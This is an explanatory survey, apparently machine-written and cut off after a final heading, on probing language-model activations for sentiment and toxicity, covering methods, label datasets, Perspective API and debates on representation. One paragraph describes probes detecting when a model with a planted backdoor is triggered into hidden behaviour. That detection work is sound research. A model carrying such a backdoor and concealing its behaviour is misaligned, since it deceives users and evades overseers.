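# Decoding sentiment and toxicity from the activations of language models

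## What it means to decode a concept from a language model's activations

Decoding a concept from a language model means predicting a property of a text from the model's activations, which are the values that the units inside the model take as it processes that text. The property might be sentiment, meaning whether the text expresses a positive or negative attitude, or toxicity, which most datasets define as language rude or hateful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Researchers record the activations, train a small classifier called a probe to predict the property from them, and measure how often the probe is right about texts it wasn't trained on.

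"The model understands toxicity" could mean that the model can define the word, that it avoids insults, that it can spot an insult phrased as a compliment, or that it has some inner comprehension that no experiment could settle. "Toxicity can be decoded from the model's activations" is a narrower claim that can be tested. The claim is that a simple classifier, called a probe, can be fitted to the activations of one layer for some of a set of labelled texts, and will then label the rest with accuracy well above chance, without access to the words themselves. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, accept a good probe score as evidence that the activations contain information about a property, but not as evidence that the model uses that information. They also don't accept a poor score as proof that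 the information is absent, since the probe may be too weak to extract it.

### Tokens, layers, neurons and the residual stream

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token becomes a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers, and the vectors pass through 32 layers.

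Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions, so that the vector at "good" in "not good" comes to depend on "not". The feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that, with h(ℓ) for the vectors after layer ℓ and leaving out some rescaling steps:

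h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After layer 20, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the first 20 layers have added at that position. It is a convenient place to look for a concept because an early layer's contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

Neurons are inside the feed-forward block. The block multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the results, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. The intermediate values are the neurons' activations. Anyone can check which texts raise a single neuron's activation, and in 2017 researchers found one unit in an older kind of network that tracked the sentiment of product reviews. Most neurons track concepts less clearly, and many respond to several seemingly unrelated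 ones, which Barez and colleagues give as a reason to study directions instead.

A direction is a vector w with as many entries as the activation vector h. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products gives the projection w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, which reduces thousands of activations to a single score. Reading one neuron is the special case in which w is 1 at that neuron and 0 everywhere else.

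### The probing procedure

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, using image-recognition networks. They attached a classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b) to each layer, where h is the layer's activations and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to 1. They trained W and b to predict what the image showed but kept the network itself fixed, so that the probes measured each layer without changing it. In ResNet-50, an image network, the share of images that the probe got wrong fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last probed layer, and it rarely rose from one probed layer to the next.

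The same paper reports that in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probes on the layers cut the error from 8% to 2% before the network had been trained, when its weights were still random. Accurate decoding therefore doesn't necessarily reflect anything the network has learned.

Language researchers adopted the procedure almost unchanged. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) applied it to three Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. They started with labelled texts, divided in advance into a training set and a test set. For one collection of film-review sentences, the training set had 6,920 items and the test set had 1,821. They ran every text through each model once (a forward pass) and recorded the residual stream after each layer. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout.

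One choice is which layer to probe. Researchers usually fit a separate probe at each layer and report the scores for all of them. If they pick the best layer by its score on the test texts, that score tends to be slightly too high, because the highest of many noisy scores has probably benefited from chance.

The researcher also has to choose a pooling method, because texts differ in length but the probe needs one vector per text. Two common methods are averaging the vectors of all the tokens and using only the last token's vector. In models that generate text from left to right, each position receives information only from earlier positions, so only the last vector can reflect the whole text. But the model also uses that vector to predict the next token, so it may not summarize the text well. Di Palma and colleagues compared six methods: the mean, the last token, the largest value of each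 activation across the text, the smallest value, a vector that joins the mean, largest and smallest values, and an average that gives more weight to tokens with higher activations.

The standard probe is logistic regression. For a pooled vector h it outputs

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where p is the predicted probability that the text is, say, toxic. Fitting means choosing the weights w and the offset b so as to minimise the average of −log p over the toxic training texts and −log(1 − p) over the others. A confident wrong answer therefore costs a great deal. This is the two-class case of Alain and Bengio's formula, and the fitting problem is convex, which means that it has no false optima in which the search could get stuck.

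A simpler method finds the direction w without a search, by subtracting the average activation vector of the non-toxic texts from that of the toxic ones. According to Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and others used this method in 2024 on a model with a planted backdoor. They built a direction from short prompts in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. Projecting activations onto that direction almost perfectly separated the inputs that triggered the hidden behaviour from those that did not.

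A probe has to be scored on held-out texts, because a linear probe with 4,096 activations as input can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 training texts, even a random one, unless the activation vectors happen to be affinely dependent. High accuracy on the training texts is therefore almost no evidence that the activations encode the concept. Researchers also train probes on control tasks with arbitrary labels to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

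Accuracy, the share of correct labels, is the most familiar score, but it depends heavily on how common each class is. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, described a collection of 1.8 million news comments, of which 8% counted as toxic. A classifier that labels every comment non-toxic would be 92% accurate on this collection. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on how common each class is. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting half. A classifier that gives every text the same score therefore has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every toxic text above every non-toxic text has an AUROC of 1.

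AUROC measures only ranking, so it needs no threshold, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a usable threshold exists. Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, showed this by testing an early version of Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, Perspective API, on simple sentences built from templates. Among sentences containing the word "gay", the scorer ranked toxic sentences above harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.98. When they compared harmless sentences containing "gay" with toxic sentences from the rest of the collection, the AUROC fell to 0.57, barely better than guessing. No single threshold could have worked both for sentences containing "gay" and for the rest.

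### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose a model had only two neurons and a researcher had six labelled texts. The last two columns of the table give each text's score along two directions.

| Text | Label | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | toxic | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| B | toxic | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| C | toxic | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | non-toxic | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
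| E | non-toxic | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| F | non-toxic | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

The toxic texts average (2, 1) and the non-toxic texts average (0, 1), so the difference of means is (2, 0). Neuron 2 has the same average in both classes, so its weight is zero and only neuron 1 affects the ranking. Of the nine pairs of a toxic and a non-toxic text, the toxic text scores higher in eight, and C and D tie in the ninth. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 8.5/9, or about 0.94.

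Assigning labels requires a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 on neuron 1 correctly labels all three toxic texts but also labels the harmless text D as toxic, for an accuracy of 5/6. Raising the threshold to 1.5 corrects the label for D but mislabels C, an insult, as harmless. The accuracy is still 5/6, and the AUROC is unchanged.

Neuron 2 helps separate toxic from non-toxic texts, even though it scores exactly 0.5 when used alone to rank the nine pairs. Along the direction (1, 0.5), every toxic text scores at least 2 and every non-toxic text at most 1.5, because the small weight on neuron 2 breaks the tie between C and D. Logistic regression can find such a direction, since it is fitted to separate the two classes, whereas the difference of means only compares their averages. With w = (2, 1) and b = −3.5, for instance, the logistic formula gives C a 0.62 probability of being toxic and D a 0.38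 probability.

The gain may not be real, because it depends on one tie among six texts, and the scores come from the same texts used to determine the direction. Finding out whether neuron 2 helps in general would require testing it on new texts.

### Where the labels come from

A probe can be no better defined than the labels it learns to predict, and the datasets differ in who or what supplied them.

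Sentiment datasets usually come from reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST, or SST-2 in its two-class version) contains film-review sentences that crowd workers rated, so its labels reflect how readers interpret each sentence. In the IMDB collection of 50,000 film reviews and the various sets of Amazon product reviews, the label comes from the reviewer's star rating. That rating reflects the reviewer's opinion of the film or product, and a one-star review may contain long stretches of neutral description. The two-class versions generally leave out examples with middling ratings, which makes the task easier than classifying ordinary prose.

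Toxicity data began largely with Jigsaw. In papers, "Jigsaw" usually refers to a dataset of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which crowd workers rated and Jigsaw released for a public competition. Civil Comments, a larger dataset introduced by Borkan and colleagues, contains comments from news sites. Its raters chose among "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". Each comment usually had up to ten raters but sometimes had more, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), and the dataset stores the proportion who found it toxic. Researchers often reduce that proportion to a majority label, as that paper does, which gives the same label to a comment that six out of ten raters called toxic and one that all ten did.

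*RealToxicityPrompts* has no human labels. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took about 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each in half, and scored both halves with Perspective API. About 22,000 of the first halves scored above 0.5 and count as toxic prompts. Because toxic text is rare on the web, they drew equal numbers of sentences from four score bands, which makes toxic text much more common in the dataset than on those pages.

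*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) is further removed from human judgement, because a machine wrote the texts as well. GPT-3 was given either hateful or harmless example sentences about one of 13 minority groups, and its continuations make up the dataset of 274,186 statements, 98.2% of them free of slurs and swear words. Each statement is labelled toxic or harmless according to the examples in its prompt. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 95% of the harmless labels but only 68% of the toxic ones. For a small part of the dataset, generated to fool an existing hate-speech classifier, they agreed with just 40% of the toxic labels. The check covered only 125 prompts. If it is representative, a detector in perfect agreement with human readers would still disagree with roughly a third of the toxic labels.

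### Why people dispute toxicity labels

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Whether a comment meets either criterion depends on who is reading it. The claim that toxic comments make people leave is also doubtful. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time there, which suggests that such posts keep some readers there as well as driving others away.

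Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, measured how much toxicity ratings depend on the rater's identity. Three groups of American raters labeled the same 25,500 Civil Comments: people who identify as African American, as LGBTQ, and as neither. Five raters from each group judged every comment on a four-point scale. The LGBTQ group's average rating differed from the "neither" group's by at least one point on 12.5% of comments, and the African American group's differed from it by that much on 12.4%.

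The disagreement ran in both directions. Overall, the LGBTQ raters were only slightly more likely than the "neither" group to call a comment toxic, and the African American raters did not differ significantly from that group. The groups differ mainly in which comments they object to. Comments with strong disagreement mentioned an identity group 71% of the time, compared with about half the time for comments without it. But with only five raters per panel, two panels from the same group would also sometimes disagree, so the raters' identity cannot explain the whole 12.5%.

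In ToxiGen's human check, all three annotators agreed on whether a statement was toxic, harmless or ambiguous in 55% of cases, and at least two agreed in 93%. Such statements are hard to label because the hate is implicit. A demeaning stereotype can be phrased as praise, in polite words and with positive sentiment, so a reader has to know the stereotype to see the insult. Automatic scorers often miss these insults, and they also overestimate the toxicity of some dialects. Goyal and colleagues cite findings that Perspective API tends to give higher toxicity scores to comments in African American English than to other comments, and that it was more likely to flag harmless tweets by drag queens than tweets by known white supremacists.

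A probe learns the biases in its labels. If a dataset marks harmless text in some dialect as toxic, the direction that best predicts the labels will partly track the dialect. Held-out texts from the same dataset are labeled with the same bias, so repeating the mistake will raise the probe's test score.

### What it means to use Perspective API as the labeller

Many studies of toxicity inside language models take their labels from Perspective, a free service that has scored short texts from 0 to 1 since 2017. In *Aligned Probing*, for example, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations over a text's tokens at every layer and fitted a linear probe to Perspective's scores. They measured success as the correlation between predicted and actual scores. A high correlation means that the activations predict Perspective's output. How much this reveals about toxicity as people judge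 it depends on how closely Perspective's scores match people's judgments.

Direct checks of Perspective's scores have been small. Three of the researchers behind RealToxicityPrompts judged 100 web documents and agreed with Perspective on 88% of them. On 100 texts written by the model GPT-2, agreement fell to 80%. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found more serious problems. Jigsaw's instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic if it was rude or likely to drive people away, although the published definition requires both. The service scored only the first 501 characters of a text. Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving the versions numbers. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, around 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, which shrank the toxic class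 by 49%. Two probing studies that use the same prompts and the same service could therefore be decoding different things.

Researchers also disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability of toxicity, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated it on a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real forum. Both can be right, but the difference matters a lot in practice. With that calibration, a score of 0.5 means that the text is as typical of harmless comments as of toxic ones. In a corpus where 8% of comments are toxic, such a text has about an 8% chance of being toxic, yet the customary cut-off of 0.5 labels it toxic.

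Such errors are hard to notice within an experiment because Perspective often supplies both the training and test labels. Google and DeepMind have also reported using it to filter language models' training text, so a model probed with Perspective's labels may have learned from text that Perspective had already filtered.

The service will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to use it to score new text or recheck an old result. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which can still serve as a reference for those texts. Probing for toxicity in new text will require human raters or another classifier. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and so reflects the same conception of toxicity.

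## Theoretical arguments about what decoding can prove

Even with perfect labels, a good probe score would support only some of the claims people make when they say "the model represents toxicity". *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, notes that researchers often take a good score as a sign of the quality, readability or extractability of the information in the activations, but that it is less clear what the score shows. The table separates five claims, ordered roughly from weak to strong, and gives an experiment that would test each.

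| Claim | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about toxicity | Train a probe of any size and score it on held-out texts |
| The information is easy to read | Allow only a simple probe, and compare it with the same kind of probe trained on word counts |
| The activations track toxicity, not something that tends to accompany it | Edit texts so that only the accompanying property changes, and check that the probe's score stays the same |
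| The model uses the information | Remove it from the activations and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way |
| The model can be wrong about toxicity | Find texts that the model handles badly, correct the activations, and check whether the output improves |

The order is only rough. A model could, for instance, use information that no simple probe can read.

### Why activations can't contain more information than the text

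The claim that a model's activations contain information about toxicity is almost trivial. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) made this argument about grammatical properties and BERT, an early transformer from Google, but the argument applies equally to toxicity.

They measure information in bits. The entropy H(T) is the average uncertainty about the label T before seeing anything. It is 1 bit if toxic and non-toxic texts are equally common, and about 0.4 bits if 8% of the texts are toxic, as in Civil Comments. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations R are known. The difference is the mutual information:

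I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody knows H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's expected loss can't be lower than it. The loss here is the average −log p used in fitting, with logarithms in base 2. Subtracting the expected loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information. If a probe has an expected loss of 0.3 bits on a balanced dataset with two labels, H(T) is 1 bit, so the activations contain at least 0.7 bits about the label.

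There is also an upper bound. The model computes the activations from the text S by a fixed function f, and the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, implies that computing on data never adds information about anything else. So the activations contain at most as much information about toxicity as the text does. If f also gives every text different activations, then someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text from them, and the same theorem applies in reverse:

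I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S)) ≥ I(T; f⁻¹(f(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal, which means the activations contain exactly as much information about toxicity as the text does.

Pimentel and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that different sentences produce different activations. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors of real numbers, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share exactly the same vector. They ignore the limited precision of computers. Pooling may discard information but can't add any, so the upper bound also holds for pooled vectors.

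This argument also applies to untrained networks, because a network with random weights would almost never give two texts the same activations. If people can recognise toxicity from the words, then practically any network's activations contain the information needed to recognise it, so finding that information is not evidence of what the model has learned.

Pimentel and colleagues argue, against common practice, that researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound on that information. They also reject the worry that a powerful probe may have "just learned the task" instead of finding structure in the activations, since the two are the same in terms of information. But a perfect probe would then measure only how predictable the label is from the text, which reveals nothing about the model.

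Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from that ideal. The researchers estimated how much BERT's activations reveal about a word's part of speech in eleven languages, and compared this with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The estimate was higher for BERT in only five languages, and by less than 9% of the label's entropy. In the other six, the estimated gain was slightly negative. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vector for a word in context determines the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of learning from limited data, which kept the probes from fully extracting the information in the activations.

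### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure of information that accounts for the difficulty of extracting it. Their example is an intercepted, encrypted message about an enemy's plans. In Shannon's theory, it contains as much information about those plans as the decrypted version, since unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But real readers have limited computation, so they can learn much more from the decrypted version.

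Their definition starts with a family V of predictors that the reader is allowed to use, such as all logistic probes. H_V(T | R) is the lowest expected loss that any member of V can achieve (strictly, the limit that members of V can approach), and H_V(T) is the lowest without seeing R. The usable information is

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

V-information equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible function. If V contains only simple functions, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information.

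Negation illustrates the difference between usable information and Shannon information. Suppose the phrases "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" are equally common, and a logistic probe's only inputs are which words occur. Let g be 1 if "good" occurs and 0 otherwise, and let n be the same for "not". The best such probe gives every phrase a 50% chance of being positive, because "good" and "not" each appear in one positive and one negative phrase. The usable information is 0 bits, although the words determine the sentiment completely. If a layer of the model also computes the product g·n, the probe can use the sum g + n − 2gn, which is 1 for the positive phrases and 0 for the negative ones. The probe can then separate them with as much confidence as its weights allow, so the usable information is 1 bit. The layer adds no Shannon information, but it combines "not" with the word that follows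 in a form the probe can use.

The main reply to the information-theoretic argument is that a linear probe's score measures how accessible the information is, which a model can increase. Many probing studies already estimate usable information without using the term. For logistic probes, the estimate is the label's entropy minus the loss. For linear probes that predict a continuous score, as in Waldis and colleagues' work on Perspective's scores, it is proportional to the share of variance that the probe explains.

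To attribute an increase in decoding accuracy to the model, a researcher has to compare the activations with something simpler, such as word counts. Even then, the increase may not come from training. In Alain and Bengio's digit-recognition network, layers with random weights made the digits easier to decode.

The choice of V is also open to dispute. Pimentel and colleagues accept that many users of simple probes care about ease of extraction, and they call for a rigorous definition of it. The number of layers in the probe can't serve as that definition, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate practically any function if the layer is wide enough. *DirectProbe* (2021) examines the geometry of the activations instead of training a classifier. A classifier tends to learn a distinction more easily when the regions occupied by different labels are farther apart.

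A property can be easy to decode without accounting for much of a model's activations. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, trained probes on a speech model and identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. They warn against concluding that the model devotes more of its activations to speakers, because the two scores have no common scale. Their alternative is to predict the activations from a list of known properties, drop one property at a time, and measure how much worse the prediction gets.

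### Construct validity

A probe may easily decode a property that isn't toxicity, even if it was meant to measure toxicity. Psychologists have long faced this problem because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly and have to infer them from test scores. They call such a property a construct, and they say a test has construct validity when evidence supports interpreting its scores as a measure of that construct.

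Convergent evidence shows that a score agrees with other measures of the same construct and changes when the construct changes. A toxicity probe's scores, for example, should agree with human ratings and rise when someone rewrites a polite comment as an insult. Agreement is stronger evidence when the measures work differently, so if a probe was trained on Perspective's labels, its agreement with Perspective on new texts is weak evidence that it measures toxicity.

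Discriminant evidence shows that the score does not depend on a different construct once the target is held fixed. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) shows with a simple calculation why accuracy can't provide this evidence. Let T be 1 for toxic comments and 0 for others, and let N be 1 for comments that mention a religious group and 0 for others. One probe outputs T, and another outputs T + 0.5N, so the second scores toxic comments 1 or 1.5 and harmless ones 0 or 0.5. Both probes rank every toxic comment above every harmless one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But adding a harmless mention of religion moves the second probe's score halfway from harmless to toxic. In experiments with edited texts, Klein found that real probes with nearly the same AUROC can differ several-fold in the size of this shift.

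In a well-known case recounted in Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025), Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that separated true from false statements using the activations of a Llama model. The probes' accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that accompanies truth in the training sets but not elsewhere. Yetman replies that such a probe still shows that the activations carry information about truth, if only indirectly. That is correct, but it supports only the weakest claim in the table. Predicting whether a toxicity probe will work on a new forum requires knowing which property it detects.

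The most obvious alternative explanation for a probe's success is that it recognises individual words. Shen and colleagues point out that a probe for grammatical categories can succeed this way because many words almost always belong to one category. Slurs could help a toxicity probe in the same way. One check, which they credit to Hewitt and others, is to test whether a probe given both the words and the activations predicts better than one given only the words.

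Discriminant tests cover only the properties that a researcher thought to test, so Klein treats passing them as necessary for validity but not as proof of it.

### Harding's criteria for representation

The tests so far concern what can be read from the activations, but the model may not use any of it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria for when activations represent a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding turns each criterion into an experiment.

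For information, the usual probing procedure is enough.

Showing that a model uses information about a property requires an intervention. The researcher alters the activations so that probes for the property become less certain, while the predictions of probes for other properties stay nearly the same. The model uses the information if its output then gets worse in the expected way. For example, a model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, that is evidence of use. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" is not evidence of use, even if the output is worse, because "was" is still singular.

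Testing for misrepresentation requires the opposite intervention. Suppose that BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that this is because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the result supports the explanation. An equivalent test for toxicity could use an insult phrased as a compliment, to which a model has responded with thanks.

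Harding calls these experiments idealised. No one can check every possible probe or every other property, so in practice the evidence is a matter of degree. Toxicity is a hard case because it overlaps with negative sentiment, anger and the mention of particular groups, and an edit that removes one may well disturb the others. Harding suggests comparing an edit's side effects with those of random changes of the same size.

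Philosophers disagree about whether something must be able to misrepresent in order to count as a representation. The argument for this requirement is that representing something differs from merely carrying information about it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) contrasts a thermometer with a rock. Both carry information about temperature, but only the thermometer seems to have the function of representing it, so its reading can be wrong.

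Yetman leaves the criterion out. On this view, success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on whether it is accurate. A driver who stays on the highways can get around with a map of Toronto that is wrong about everything except the highways, while someone who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats the criterion as redundant, but only for identifying beliefs.

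The experiment seems worth doing for toxicity whatever the result, because a successful correction would explain a particular mistake. Yetman's conditions also require the internal state to play a causal role. The state must carry information that the system can use, using it must enable behaviour that holds up under small changes in circumstances, and the state must be part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

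### The same debate about brain scans

Harding's experiments rely on probes to stand in for the model's later layers. No one knows in advance how those layers use the activations, so the researcher assumes they use them roughly as a small, successful and usually linear probe would. Neuroscientists have long made a similar assumption about the brain. They train linear classifiers on patterns of activity in brain scans to predict what a person is looking at, and often conclude that the activity represents whatever they could decode.

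Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. (Colin Klein is not the Klein who tested probes with edited texts.) They reconstruct the reasoning behind it as follows. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, other parts of the brain must be able to decode it. Neurons plausibly do this by combining their inputs roughly linearly. A linear classifier therefore approximates how the brain itself decodes the pattern, so what the classifier finds is probably what the brain represents.

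The objection is that a linear classifier uses any difference that improves its accuracy, whether or not the brain uses that difference. Ritchie and colleagues illustrate this with visual motion. Most cells in V5/MT+, a brain area specialised for motion, respond to a particular direction. In the primary visual cortex, V1, fewer than half of the neurons are sensitive to motion. Yet in one study a classifier reached 86% accuracy with scans of V1 and only 65% with scans of V5/MT+. The gap probably reflects a response bias in V1 that has little to do with how the brain encodes motion.

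Failing to decode information from a language model or a brain doesn't show that the information is absent. In macaque monkeys, researchers could not decode the identity of a face from scans of certain brain areas, although recordings from single neurons showed that those areas represent it strongly.

Ritchie and colleagues regard a link to behaviour as better evidence than decoding alone that the brain uses the information, but still not enough. In one experiment on recognising shapes, the shape could be decoded from two brain areas, but from one of them only when the person answered correctly, which suggests that this area influenced the answer. But an area's information may merely correlate with information that the brain uses elsewhere.

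Part of this criticism does not apply to language models. Each point in a brain scan averages over many neurons, so the classifier may pick up an artefact of the measurement, whereas a language-model researcher can record the exact numbers that the next layer receives. Linear classifiers can still exploit any difference between two classes of text, and thousands of activations offer many ways to separate them, none of which the later layers may use. Language-model researchers have a better way to check for this, because they can change any activation and run the model again. Studies that do so have found directions that affect the output, as well as accurate probes whose directions seem to have little effect on it.

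### Does representing toxicity mean having the concept?

A model could meet all of Harding's criteria, and philosophers would still disagree about whether it has the concept of toxicity.

Some think that little more than successful decoding is needed to show that a model represents sentiment or toxicity. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if mental representation consists in carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. Harding cites others who hold that the content of an internal state depends on its role. On that view, a state that responds to insults but not to quotations of them, and that leads the model to object or soften its reply, has much of what the concept of toxicity requires.

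Yetman defends a more limited claim, that representations drive some of what language models do, and takes no position on whether models have concepts or understanding. The main alternative is that models look up memorised patterns. Against this, Yetman cites a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Even when its training data lacked a quarter of the game tree, 99.98% of its moves in ordinary games were legal, which is hard to explain by memorisation. But Yetman adds that behaviour alone never proves that a system has a representation. A driver who reaches an unfamiliar school may have a map, or may have turned right at every corner. Likewise, a model that avoids insults may represent toxicity or may just avoid a few hundred words, and internal tests can help distinguish these cases.

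Those who set stricter criteria than Harding's do so for different reasons. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) starts from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of what concepts must be. One requirement is that they combine predictably, as "gray" and "car" do in "gray car". Experiments can still test these stricter criteria. The neural networks in the study met several of them but failed those concerning causality.

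Other critics, including Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, doubt that a system can learn meaning from text alone. Evidence against memorisation does not resolve this doubt, because a model might generalise well over words even if the words don't refer to anything. Some defenders of language models partly agree. Harding says that Mollo and Millière think an internal state's role can't by itself determine what the state refers to, and that the model's task has to involve the world in some way.

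This objection is stronger for toxicity than for sentiment. Whether a review is positive depends largely on what its words express, and Harding notes that the problem of reference is simpler for linguistic properties. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity also mentions people leaving a discussion, which happens outside the text. A model can learn what people write about being insulted and which comments raters mark as toxic. Evidence that it uses this knowledge would justify the claim that it represents toxicity as raters judge it, but not yet the claim that it represents the effect on readers.

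## Studies of single neurons and small sets of units

A single unit is the smallest thing a researcher can probe. A probe that reads one unit has little to fit besides a threshold, so it can't score well by learning the task itself. It is also easy to check which texts activate the unit, and to change it. One unit can provide almost all the signal needed to classify sentiment in reviews, while the evidence suggests that toxicity is spread across many units that each contribute a little.

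### The sentiment unit of 2017

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network at OpenAI to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of Amazon product reviews. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one byte at a time and updates a running memory, in this model a single layer of 4,096 units. Training took a month on four graphics cards and used 82 million reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text, with no labels for sentiment.

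The researchers then ran labelled texts through the network, recorded the 4,096 memory values after the last byte, and fitted a logistic regression classifier to them. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the classifier was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, an ensemble of 30 models. According to OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier needed only 11 labelled examples to match one earlier network that had trained on all 6,920, and 232 to match the previous best system.

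"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" fitted its sentiment classifier with an L1 penalty, which adds λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|) to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows at the same rate whether a weight is small or large, so the fit sets a weight to exactly zero unless using that unit lowers the classification loss by more than it adds to the penalty. The resulting classifier used surprisingly few units, which led to the discovery that one of them predicts sentiment very well by itself.

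After the network read an IMDB film review, this unit's value usually fell into one of two well-separated clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held almost all the sentiment information the network retained. The best systems of the time, trained on sentiment labels, reached about 94%.

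The unit's value was a running estimate of sentiment. It jumped at words like "best" and "horrendous", but it also changed at the ends of phrases. In a sentence complaining that most of something "got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence. A list of positive and negative words wouldn't produce the second drop, because "in the film" expresses no sentiment.

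The researchers also generated new reviews while holding the unit at 1 or −1 throughout. At 1, the network wrote positive reviews, including one that begins "Best hammock ever!" At −1, it wrote complaints, although some contained positive sentences. The researchers suggest that this may reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. They printed ten samples and didn't measure how often the method worked, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, the experiment shows that the unit affects what the network writes, which decoding alone could not show.

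On a collection of 598,000 Yelp reviews, the full set of units reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only short word sequences. Accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. Radford and colleagues suggest that performance was probably limited because Yelp reviewers write about hospitality and atmosphere, which hardly come up in product reviews, and because the network's memory of a long text mostly reflected the last few sentences.

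It is still unclear why sentiment ended up in one unit. Tracking whether a review is positive helps a network predict the rest of it, so training favors keeping that information. An LSTM also multiplies each unit's memory value by that unit's own gate, which may encourage it to store one concept in one unit. The closest equivalent in a transformer is the feed-forward block, which applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. This is one reason most researchers looking for single units in transformers search those blocks.

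### Was the unit special?

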